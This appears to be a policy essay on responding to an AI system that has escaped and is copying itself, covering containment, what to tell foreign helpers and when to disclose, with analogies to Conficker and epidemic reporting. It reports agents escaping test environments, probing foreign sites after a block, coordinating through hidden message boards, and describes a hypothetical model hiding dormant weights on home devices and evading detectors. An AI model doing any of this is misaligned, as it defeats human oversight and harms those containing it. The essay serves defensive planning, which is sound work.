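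The variety of software on the internet also offers less protection against a spreading AI system than it did against older worms. Conficker's writers had to choose a flaw in advance, whereas an AI system can look for a different one on each machine.

Rohlf's argument about resources has lasted better. Suitable chips are still scarce outside data centres, renting them is expensive, and stealing them attracts attention. Rohlf acknowledged that an agent could get round this by accepting lower accuracy to run on less computing power, and small models have since improved enough to make that a serious possibility. Rohlf also recognised that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers", so the threat of arrest would not deter an AI system.

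METR's more recent evidence is about AI companies' own computers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their strongest internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw or remove information before publication, so the report may understate the problem.

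To spread on its own initiative, an AI system would have to try to copy itself as well as be able to. By the end of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its tests, although the models' measured ability to do it had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Models have tried to copy themselves in other experiments, usually after researchers set up a situation that encouraged it. If a person released an AI worm on purpose, it could spread without the model having developed this tendency.

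Nobody has yet shown that an AI system could keep spreading against real defences, and METR's figure of millions is still a projection. But it no longer seems reasonable to call the risk "extremely low". Company safeguards may not give much warning. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that OpenAI no longer makes model releases depend on tests of autonomous replication, and that Anthropic has dropped this ability from the thresholds for one of its main levels of protection.

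### Containment before cleaning

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what a government might do once an AI system is outside anyone's control. The framework covers only very serious cases, which it first divides into those where people could regain control at great cost and those where they could not. Planning a response makes sense only for the recoverable cases. For the others, Gruetzemacher recommends work in advance, such as fitting power stations with manual shut-offs that no computer can override.

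Recoverable cases can be accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to follow, as automated trading programs have done in stock markets. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers that would stop the systems until someone found the cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. The authorities would escalate from isolating particular machines to shutting down groups of data centres and parts of the network, keeping each measure in place until they had checked that it worked. The framework's last step, cutting off power and other critical infrastructure, would do enormous harm in itself.

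Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial systems by how capable they are and how widely they have established themselves. A capable system that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable computers and networks, during a short period Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window. A terabyte model would be in this window while its copies were still in a few data centres. At the other extreme is a swarm of less capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, which is hard to remove because there are so many of them. A small model running on many home computers would be a system of this kind.

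Gruetzemacher puts containment first for every kind of system and aims it at what the system needs to survive, including data centres, networks and electricity. The next step, "threat neutralization", includes finding and removing the remaining copies, which resembles cleaning up a botnet. The authorities have to finish this before they lift containment, or the system can resume from where it was. This order mattered less with Conficker, because the worm stayed fairly harmless once its operator had gone.

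Dormant copies would make the cleaning much harder. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the system. Gruetzemacher admits that a model divided among home devices might run extremely slowly, and nobody has reported an AI system hiding this way. But storing weights requires much less hardware than running them. A terabyte model divided among a thousand devices would take up one gigabyte on each, and the devices would not need AI chips. A search limited to computers powerful enough to run the model would miss all of them.

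The example also shows a problem with public warnings. People need to know when restrictions will end, but the dormant program could use an announcement to decide when to act.

The framework barely covers other countries, which Gruetzemacher lists among its main limitations. If a system had established itself in several countries, a government would have to choose between coordinating with the other states and violating their sovereignty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that no authority could enforce a shutdown of self-replicating AI agents across all of their hosts, even though people could still trace the agents' actions to the organisation that first deployed them.

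Acting without permission would be harder to defend than it was with Emotet, because an AI system's copies might not fetch updates from anywhere. To remove them, the police would then have to break into each foreign computer, or release a program that did so, and could not claim that the computer had contacted their server first.

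## Deciding what foreign helpers must be told

A government that wants to stop an escaped AI system without breaking into foreign computers has to ask people abroad for help and decide how much to tell them. It could reveal how to recognise the program, how it works, where it came from and how it got out. Different helpers need different parts of this information, and revealing each part has different drawbacks for the government.

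### Who needs to know what

To block a botnet's domain names, a registry needs only the names and a believable reason to act. A hosting firm needs the addresses of the servers it should disconnect, and preferably some sign of the program that it can check for itself, since a wrongly disconnected customer may sue. Telling foreign helpers how to recognise the program carries little political risk, but an operator who learns which signs the defenders are using can change them.

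Cloud companies also need to know how the program works. If it steals passwords, the company has to shut down a captured machine and cancel the passwords on it, or the program may come back through another machine. But a good description of how the program breaks into computers may also help someone build another one.

Police need to know where the program came from to arrest anyone, and a foreign court will usually want evidence before it allows a search. Governments need to know the origin to work out whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack. But naming the origin exposes the originating state to blame, claims for compensation and perhaps retaliation.

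Few helpers need to know how the program escaped. Other AI developers do, because they may have the same weakness, and so do governments trying to judge whether the escape was an accident. Describing the gap in a laboratory's security could help thieves steal its other models and may show that the laboratory was careless.

| What the state reveals | Who needs it | Main cost of revealing it |
|---|---|---|
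| How to recognise the program | Registries, hosting firms, cloud companies, police | The operator or the AI system may change the signs |
| How it works | Cloud companies, police technicians | Others may imitate it |
| Where it came from | Police looking for a suspect, governments | Blame, compensation claims, retaliation |
| How it got out | Governments, other AI developers | Exposes weak security or carelessness |

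A technical notice covers only how to recognise the program and just enough about how it works for people to block it, while full disclosure covers everything in the table.

### What the registries knew about Conficker

Conficker is the best evidence that a technical notice can be enough to get foreign help. The registries for more than 100 domain endings received a briefing on the threat and a list of domain names, and most of them helped without knowing who wrote the worm. Nobody has publicly identified its author, although Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. The Rendon Group records that version A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before it ran, so some researchers suspected a Ukrainian who wanted to avoid breaking local law, while others suspected a government.

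The registries' reasons for helping had little to do with Conficker's author. Ritchie (2009), of the Canadian registry, told a meeting in Sydney that registries had to act because inaction would have led to repeated abuse of their own domains. The next day, Van Roste (2009) presented *Conficker Survey*, which found that 61% of the country-code registries surveyed had heard about the worm from ICANN and 39% from the media. None had heard about it from national authorities.

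Only 32% of the surveyed registries had blocked names or registered them for researchers, but the worm did not use every country's domain ending. Ritchie reported that it had targeted half of the registries at the Sydney session. The survey also appears to have had only 28 replies, since its percentages all fit that total.

Some helpers could work out the technical details themselves. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab worked with OpenDNS, a service that looks up domain names, to compute a year's worth of Conficker's names. OpenDNS could then send its users' infected machines to the defenders' sinkholes even if the operator had bought a name. The defenders did keep some things back, and asked for part of a research paper on the worm to be removed before it was published.

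The Avalanche takedown also suggests that hosting firms need to be told little, since they disconnected most of the network's servers after receiving ordinary abuse notices. The police needed much more information because they wanted to search homes and arrest people.

Conficker is a limited precedent for two reasons. First, the defenders said nothing about who wrote the worm because they didn't know, whereas an originating state would be hiding something it knew. Helpers who found out later might be slower to act on its next notice. Second, blocking a meaningless domain name causes a registry little trouble. To contain an AI system, the state might ask a company to shut down a data centre or a government to disconnect part of its national network, and either will want to know why.

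They may also need to know whether the AI system is working against its pursuers, because Gruetzemacher recommends different measures for accidental and adversarial cases. A government could not tell which case it faced from a list of file names and addresses.

### When the origin changes the response

The best evidence for telling foreign helpers more comes from role-playing exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior American officials advising the president.

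In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through networks worldwide, and had begun to take over factories, though the agents' goals were unknown.

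Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was made up entirely of these officials, while another had only one.

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system had done it, they thought the United States would have to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread. They saw confrontation and cooperation as mutually exclusive, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking it for close help.

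They did find some steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A technical notice would be enough for those steps, but not for the decision about China.

If the roles were reversed, and an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and shut down the water pumps in a Chinese city, Chinese officials who reasoned as RAND's players did would first ask whether the United States had attacked them. They might well find out that the model was American. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examines how to identify the models and software behind AI-run attacks, and if such methods work, an originating state cannot count on staying anonymous. An American technical notice that left out the origin could then look like part of the attack, so the American government might have to explain where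 the system came from before China would help.

China might not believe the explanation, since a government that had attacked on purpose would probably also call it an accident. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials think an attack and an accident equally likely, and that a guilty government would claim an accident 90% of the time, while an innocent government that explained itself would always do so. The claim alone should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to about 53%. If it came with laboratory records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 92%. A government that admits the origin may therefore also have to show how the system got out. RAND's players, too, wanted a way to tell an accident from an attack.

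Four exercises cannot show how real governments would behave. The players spoke for the country under attack, and none had to decide whether to admit that a system had escaped from an American laboratory. Nobody represented the Chinese government. The scenario also told the players that AI agents were responsible, so it did not test whether they would have believed a foreign government that said so. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, and Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without counting how many players held each view. Still, the groups all got stuck on who had done it, even though their members were so different.

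### Fingerprints, test access and weights

Conficker's defenders could give each registry an exact list of domain names, but an AI system may be harder to describe. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) reports on an experimental AI-driven intrusion program that used different commands each time it ran, so a fixed list of commands would have been a poor way to recognise it. The program also got stuck in loops of similar commands, which made it conspicuous. The paper therefore recommends watching for chains of actions.

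Behaviour alone can mislead, however. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, distinguishes a program's behaviour from its identity. Behaviour includes the commands it runs and the timing of its connections. Identity covers which software it is and which outside services it contacts. If an AI agent and an ordinary script behave identically, any detector that looks only at behaviour must give both the same verdict. For example, it could not tell an agent that regularly contacts an AI company's servers from a script that contacts a software library in exactly the same way.

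The argument applies only to exact matches. According to the paper, real agents may differ from scripts in ways that better detectors could pick up, such as the rhythm in which a model's text arrives. But a spreading AI system that carried its own model would not need to contact an AI company, which would remove one useful clue to its identity. A notice should therefore include identifying details as well as behaviour.

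*Signals in the Noise* (2026) rates how well outside analysts could detect different signs of an uncontrolled AI system. Timing is the weakest sign, because a capable system could easily imitate human pauses. Patterns in the system's decisions are moderately useful and show up mainly over a whole attack. The most reliable single sign is the system's output, such as work far more thorough than the task requires. These ratings are provisional because they rest on expert interviews and the existing literature.

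Governments would also need a common way to describe how serious the situation was. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 and seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the harm remain. A notice could give the warning level without naming the system's origin. The level would be of little use to a hosting firm, which needs something to search for.

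Producing the behavioural description may require running the AI system. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers gave web-browsing agents tasks and recorded their network traffic and browser use to tell them apart. The originating state could do the same with the escaped model and share only the results. Helpers who did not trust those results, or wanted to test their own defences, would ask for access to the model.

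Even close allies have had trouble getting such access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before an American review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

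About 16 days later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the US government had reversed its decision. That is quick for a policy dispute, but copies that doubled every five days would have multiplied about ninefold in that time. A laboratory might not be free to help on its own, either. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

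The weights are even more sensitive. A rival that obtained them could run the model without paying for its development, adapt it for military use and look for weaknesses in related models. Most helpers do not need the weights. To find an exact copy of a file, they need only its hash, a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. Compressing the model or changing a single number in it produces a different hash, so helpers would also need other signs to recognise altered copies. Governments that wanted to test their defences could send specialists to work with the model in the originating state.

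But keeping the weights from helpers may not keep them secret. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes agents that copy a model's weights to each machine they capture, so whoever seizes such a machine also gets the model. Even a technical notice therefore carries a risk that Conficker's lists did not. If the originating state published the hash, a rival's police would know exactly which file to keep. A government might therefore hesitate to ask a rival for help, even if many of the copies were running in that rival's country.

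### Who else might read the notice

A notice may also reach the program's operator. The Conficker Working Group began as an email list of nine people, according to CircleID, and grew to at least 300, some of whom feared that Conficker's author was reading the list. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9% with nine members and 95% with 300.

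Nobody has shown that the author was on the list, but he or she was clearly following the defenders. Version B used an encryption method that researchers had published barely two months earlier. Four days after Microsoft announced the working group, a new version appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain name. The author could have learned enough from the public announcement to make that change.

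Piscitello notes that the group's members did not consistently classify, encrypt or sign sensitive information, and doubts that anyone could have listed everyone who had received it. Members could not solve this by leaving out people they didn't trust, because those people might own infected machines. As one member told The Rendon Group, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust".

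Microsoft has faced a similar problem with its programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its software. It notified members of a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, on three dates in June and July 2025, and hackers exploited SharePoint flaws widely that July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes a security expert who thought a member of the programme was the most likely source of a leak, though no one seems to have proved this publicly.

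After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft gave less detail in its early warnings to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These companies now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the flaw (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). An originating state could likewise give some countries less detail than others. But a vaguer notice to Chinese companies could leave many copies of an AI system running, since China has a little over 30% of the publicly reachable servers that run open models with Ollama.

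Even if nobody leaked the notice, a copy of an AI system running on a hosting firm's network might read the firm's email and change its behaviour before the staff finished their search. In one of the RAND exercises, players pointed out that a rogue AI system would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate, trusted channel. A government could also send each recipient only the details it needs, as ICANN did with the lists of names, and hold back some signs of the program in case the system learned to hide the signs that had been shared.

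### Two notices about one escape

In an invented case, an unreleased AI model escapes from a laboratory in a frontier state on 20 January. Its weights take up 60 gigabytes. It spreads to rented and hacked servers, doubling about every five days, but the laboratory does not notice until 1 March. By 4 March there are about 400 copies in 19 countries. The government could send this technical notice:

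> A self-copying AI program is running on about 400 servers in 19 countries, and the number doubles about every five days. Look for a 60-gigabyte file that matches the attached hash. Some copies may have compressed the file, so also look for servers that send very large files to several machines they have not contacted before. Ordinary AI work can produce the same traffic, so check which programs the server was running. If you find a copy, disconnect the server, delete the file, and cancel all passwords and access keys stored on it. Then phone the emergency contact and give the time and the number of servers.

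Nothing in this notice is false, but a reader would probably assume that the government had merely discovered the program. Owners are also asked to delete the file without being told that the government wants to protect a secret model. Those who comply will destroy evidence that their own police might want.

For full disclosure, the government would add:

> The program is an unreleased model from a laboratory in our country. We did not release it on purpose, and nobody controls it. It left a test environment on 20 January through an internet connection that the laboratory should have closed, and the laboratory noticed on 1 March. Your specialists may examine the laboratory's records and interview its staff. The model can find flaws in common server software and change its own code. It can also read email on captured machines, so we ask you not to discuss your response on them. We have not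 seen it interfere with power or water systems, but we have not tested whether it could. We ask you not to delete or copy the file. We also ask you to disconnect the server and seal its disks until our specialists and yours can examine them together. You may test your detection methods on the model at a secure site in our country.

| Recipient | What the technical notice lets it do | What full disclosure adds |
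|---|---|---|
| Registry | Nothing, because the copies do not use domain names | Nothing |
| Hosting firm or cloud company | Find and disconnect copies | Search records back to 20 January and keep its plans off captured machines |
| Police | Help owners find copies | Preserve evidence and question the laboratory's staff instead of looking for a hacker |
| Another AI developer | Check its own servers | Look for a similar connection in its own test environments |
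| Foreign government | Warn companies and coordinate the search | Check whether it was an accident, prepare for what the model can do and seek compensation |

The government could move the warning about email into the technical notice with almost no downside. It could also add the date of 20 January, though that might help someone trace the laboratory. The government would find it harder to say that nobody controls the program without explaining how it knows. If a foreign government found copies in its power company's network and had only the technical notice, it would probably keep looking for whoever sent them.

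## Deciding when to ask for help, and whether needing it is a reason to disclose early

In the invented case, the government could send a notice on 4 March, when there were about 400 copies, or say nothing and try to shut them all down first. If it tried for two weeks while the copies kept doubling, it would end up asking for help against about 2,800 of them and explaining why it had waited.

Needing foreign help seems to give a government a selfish reason to speak early. The argument has six premises:

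1. The system is running in other countries.
2. The government cannot contain it alone.
3. Other countries will help only if the government discloses the escape.
4. Their help is worth less the longer the government waits.
5. The government knows all this while there is still time.
6. Early disclosure gains the government more than it costs.

If all six are true, even a government that cares only about its own country should disclose early.

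### When a government would need help

A spreading system would probably cross a border early, because rentable or poorly secured servers exist almost everywhere. AI agents already reach foreign computers without anyone sending them there. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents, describes agents doing ordinary data searches. When a security service blocked one download, an agent probed the website of an Australian government health institute for weaknesses. The agent was not copying itself, but its search still involved another country.

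Even a frontier state such as the United States would need some help from abroad. If the model is very large, the United States nearly controls most of the computers that matter, since only about a fifth of the world's AI computing power seems to be beyond its direct reach. But if it removed the copies in the other four-fifths in a day, the remaining copies could multiply back to the old total in about 12 days. If the model is small, it would need almost as much help as other countries.

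A technical notice is enough for many helpers, though not all. Needing help is therefore a stronger reason to send a notice early than to make a full disclosure early.

Help is less useful the later it comes, because there are more copies to find, but a very hasty notice may list the wrong signs. Hosting firms may then disconnect innocent customers and act more slowly on the next notice. If the number of copies doubles every five days, one more day of checking means about 15% more copies, which may be worth accepting, but waiting two weeks and hoping for the best is much harder to justify.

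### What the government knows, and when

The assumption most likely to fail is that the government will know in time. From 26 May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI were reaching the internet through a flaw in an internal store of software packages. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an OpenAI team noticed problem behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. In July, agents broke into servers at the model repository Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. These agents were not spreading copies of themselves, but a system that did so and doubled every five days would have grown more than a thousandfold between the first warning and 20 July.

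Partial success can also look like containment. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages the agents had left one another there, and resumed its evaluations after a partial fix. Four days later, the agents had set up their message board again. A government that had just shut down most copies of a spreading system could make a similar mistake, since any copies still running would be the ones it had failed to find. When Anthropic first searched for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests, it found three, and a later review found a fourth.

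It takes even longer to be certain that help is necessary. The clearest proof that a government cannot contain a system alone is a failed attempt, and by then help is less useful. The government therefore has to act on an estimate. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, in which case there may not be time to act even on an estimate.

The company may know that its system is spreading long before its government does. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported in September that American law had no broad requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly before it caused concrete harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to narrower duties in California, where a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. If the number of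 copies doubled every five days, 400 copies would become 3,200 by the 15-day deadline.

A company also has its own reasons to keep quiet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests that developers and governments may suppress information about risks if nothing protects them from the legal and reputational consequences of sharing it. Participants proposed safe-harbour rules to give some protection to those who come forward. Local health officials face comparable obstacles. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* found that politics, bureaucracy, and shortages of staff and laboratory capacity hinder outbreak reporting below the national level. Anyone arguing for early disclosure therefore has to persuade the company first and then the government.

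A government can shorten the first step by requiring companies to report incidents to it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the United States began to do this in October. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing in May and August. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. This should help when a company knows about an incident but hesitates to report it, though it cannot help when the company has not noticed the incident.

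### Comparing early disclosure with a quiet attempt

Suppose a government suspects that it needs help. It can disclose now, or it can try to contain the system quietly and disclose only if that fails. The choice depends on six quantities:

- q, the chance that it contains the system quietly and alone
- L, the loss to its own country if containment fails
- h0 and h1, the chances of containment with early help and with late help
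- C and C′, the costs of early and late disclosure, such as blame, compensation and lost trade

The expected loss from disclosing now is C + (1 − h0)L. The expected loss from waiting is (1 − q)[C′ + (1 − h1)L], because the government loses nothing if the quiet attempt works.

With invented values of L = 100, C = 5, C′ = 8, h0 = 0.9 and h1 = 0.6, disclosing now has an expected loss of 15, which is 5 from the disclosure itself plus a 10% chance of losing 100. Waiting has an expected loss of 48(1 − q), because a failed quiet attempt leads to a loss of 8 from disclosure and a 40% chance of losing 100. The two are equal when q is about 69%, so a government that thinks its quiet attempt is more likely than that to succeed will stay silent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

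| Assumption | Cost of disclosing now | Cost of waiting | Silence is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 15 | 48(1 − q) | 69% |
| The country bears only 30% of the loss | 8 | 20(1 − q) | 60% |
| The loss is ten times as large | 105 | 408(1 − q) | 74% |
| Late help works as well as early help | 15 | 18(1 − q) | 17% |
| Late help works only 20% of the time | 15 | 88(1 − q) | 83% |
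| Helpers demand a price of 10 whenever the government asks | 25 | 58(1 − q) | 57% |
| There is a 50% chance that others discover the secret, at an extra cost of 20 | 15 | 10 + 48(1 − q) | 90% |

The decision depends heavily on how much value help loses with delay. If late help were as good as early help, a government with even a one-in-five chance of succeeding alone would try that first. The decision also depends on the country's share of the loss, because a government that expects most of the damage to happen abroad has less to gain from foreign help. If its country would bear less than about 13% of the loss, the government would do better never to disclose, even after the quiet attempt had failed, and a company may well bear a share that small.

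A tenfold loss raises the threshold only from 69% to 74% because the formulas give early help a fixed 90% chance of success, however well the government could have done alone. In practice, the government could ask for help and continue its own efforts. Suppose instead that early help rescues 90% of the cases in which the government would have failed alone. Disclosing now then costs 5 + 10(1 − q), and silence costs less only if q is above about 87%. With the tenfold loss, that threshold rises to about 98%. The fixed 90% chance may still suit an AI system that reads the news and hides once it learns that many countries are looking for it, because disclosure could then spoil the government's own attempt.

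A government that overestimates q may stay silent when it should disclose. With the starting values, a government that puts q at 80% expects a loss of 9.6 from waiting and 15 from disclosing, so it waits. If q is really 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 24, and disclosing would have been much better. Officials who may be to blame for the escape have a motive to believe the higher figure. To guard against this, the government could ask people outside both the laboratory and the responsible ministry to estimate q, or set a date in advance on which it would disclose unless the number of copies was falling.

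A technical notice changes the choice more than any of these adjustments. Suppose it carries a penalty of only 1 because it leaves out the embarrassing parts. If the government discloses nothing more, the notice beats full disclosure when it gives more than an 86% chance of containment. If the government can instead send the notice first and disclose fully later should the copies keep spreading, the notice needs only about a 71% chance of success to beat immediate full disclosure. It beats silence if it raises the chance of containment by just over two percentage points.

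The notice might also lead someone to the laboratory. If it made discovery 20 percentage points more likely, with an extra loss of 20, it would have to improve the chance of containment by about 10 points to be better than silence. That still seems a small improvement to expect from a warning to every country where the copies are running. On these numbers, needing help is a strong reason to send an early notice but a much weaker reason to admit at once where the system came from. The case for admitting it is stronger if an important helper, such as a rival whose power stations are under attack, will not act without an explanation.

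### How countries decide whether to report an epidemic

Governments face a similar choice when they find a disease outbreak. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. The epidemic itself cost Peru far less in health and productivity, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

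Malani and Laxminarayan set out the decision as a game between a country, its trading partners and the World Health Organization (WHO). The country invests in surveillance, may detect an outbreak, and then decides whether to report it. If it does, the WHO sends medical aid and the trading partners impose sanctions to protect themselves. The country reports only if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y,

where S is the cost of the sanctions, p(0) is the chance of an epidemic without aid, p(c) is the chance with aid, and y is the loss an epidemic would cause at home. Suppose, for example, that an epidemic would cost the country 100 and aid would cut its probability from 60% to 20%. The aid is worth 40, so the country reports if it expects sanctions to cost no more than that. Deaths abroad do not enter the calculation, just as a frontier state may ignore damage in other countries.

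However, sanctions do not always discourage reporting. Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with countries that have reported nothing, because they fear an outbreak that nobody has detected or admitted. Malani and Laxminarayan give the example of Vietnam, which banned poultry from 16 countries in 2005. A country already under such restrictions loses less by reporting. If the country in the example above loses 15 because of suspicion, it will accept sanctions of up to 55. Foreign governments might similarly restrict AI services from a frontier state they suspect of hiding escapes. If the state lost 3 from these restrictions for as long as it stayed silent, the 69% threshold would rise to about 73%.

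Better detection can also discourage disclosure. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) concludes that more accurate tests may not lead to more disclosure. Trading partners find a positive result more credible when the test is more accurate, so they react more harshly to it. Records proving that an escaped model came from a particular laboratory could likewise make an admission more damaging, although foreign governments may want that proof before they believe the escape was an accident.

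Those who do not expect to report a problem also have less reason to look for one. In the 2007 version, countries that will not report invest nothing in surveillance. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that a country cannot control an outbreak by itself. The effect is weaker for AI because a frontier state may find a model early enough to shut it down at home. But a company may still search its records less carefully if it expects a discovery to bring only punishment.

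The best evidence that incentives affect what countries actually report comes from meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied what 54 countries told the WHO. In 1988 Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to Mecca to be vaccinated against meningitis, which gave governments a reason to hide outbreaks so that officials would not single out their citizens. Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year. From 1996 an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics. The trend then reversed, and about 6% more countries reported each year.

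The countries that had usually reported few cases reacted most. They could expect others to believe them if they said they had no meningitis, while countries with frequent epidemics could not. A state with many advanced laboratories and a record of incidents may also struggle to convince others that no AI system has escaped.

The study does not prove that incentives caused the changes. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method alongside the vaccine scheme, and the fall after 1988 looks less certain when compared with measles reporting over the same years. But *Concealing Disease*, which examined how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also found that delays came from unwillingness as well as inability. An international duty to report may not be enough. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* points out that governments that accept one can still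 play an outbreak down.

When a country reports a disease outbreak, the WHO provides aid and trading partners impose sanctions, and the two do not coordinate. With an escaped AI system, the same foreign governments might do both, so they could promise lighter sanctions in return for an early warning. Malani and Laxminarayan's reasoning suggests that such a promise would be hard to believe in a single emergency. Once the governments have the report, each will do whatever protects it best, and the originating state can foresee this.

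### How other countries might respond

Foreign governments could demand concessions in return for their help. A rival might ask for access to the escaped model, or for an end to restrictions on chip exports, before it shut down a data centre. In the table, concessions valued at 10 lower the threshold for silence from 69% to 57%. But helpers may demand more from a more desperate government. If they would ask for 10 now and 20 after a failed quiet attempt, the threshold is 63%. A helper can also demand less if copies are running on its own territory, because refusing to act would harm its own companies.

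Helpers may have too few specialists to assist everyone. In *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, Saak and Hennessy consider local health agencies that may request help strategically because the state or federal agency they turn to cannot grant every request. A government facing an escaped AI system might likewise ask early to secure a place in the queue, or exaggerate the danger. If governments often exaggerated, helpers would learn to discount early warnings, and honest governments would get less help.

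A more cynical government might expect foreigners to fight the copies on their own networks whether or not it discloses anything, so it would get their help while staying silent. Hugging Face, for example, investigated the break-in on its servers before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the government has a 40% chance of succeeding alone, and foreign defenders without its information would succeed in half of the remaining cases, the combined chance is 70%, just above the threshold for silence.

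The same incident shows the weakness of relying on this. Hugging Face's security system detected signs of an attack but rated the alert too low to call the staff on duty. A notice describing what to look for might have helped. Foreign defenders who work hard enough to contain the system are also likely to collect evidence of its origin, so the government cannot count on both getting their help and keeping its secret.

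The strongest argument against a government staying silent is that others may find out. If there is a 50% chance of that, and being caught adds 20 to the loss, the government needs a 90% chance of succeeding quietly to justify waiting. If being caught adds 30, silence is no better than disclosing even when quiet success is certain. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* found that reports of disease outbreaks tended to come sooner where the internet and free press were stronger.

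But investigators can find the program without finding who made it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A government may therefore accept a high risk that somebody will notice the copies, if it thinks nobody will trace them to its laboratory. The threat of discovery will affect its decision about early disclosure only to the extent that it expects foreign investigators to trace them.

### Acting alone

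A government that does not want to ask for help would first give orders to its own companies, including those with data centres abroad. It could also secretly break into foreign computers and delete the copies. Suppose this raised its chance of success from 60% to 75% but carried a 50% risk of discovery, which would add a loss of 20. The expected loss from waiting would rise from 19.2 to 22, so the break-ins would leave the government worse off. The loss from discovery might also be higher than 20, because the government would have to explain both the escape and the break-ins.

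Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice in a much worse situation. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper looks at three measures that might work on a global scale:

- exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground
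- shutting down the internet
- releasing other AI programs against the rogue system

The pulse might harm people more than it harms the AI system. Buildings, possibly including the data centres that would be the main targets, weaken it, while power lines are more exposed. Nobody could know the effect without trying it. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Unless the United States convincingly explained its plan first, other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might strike back.

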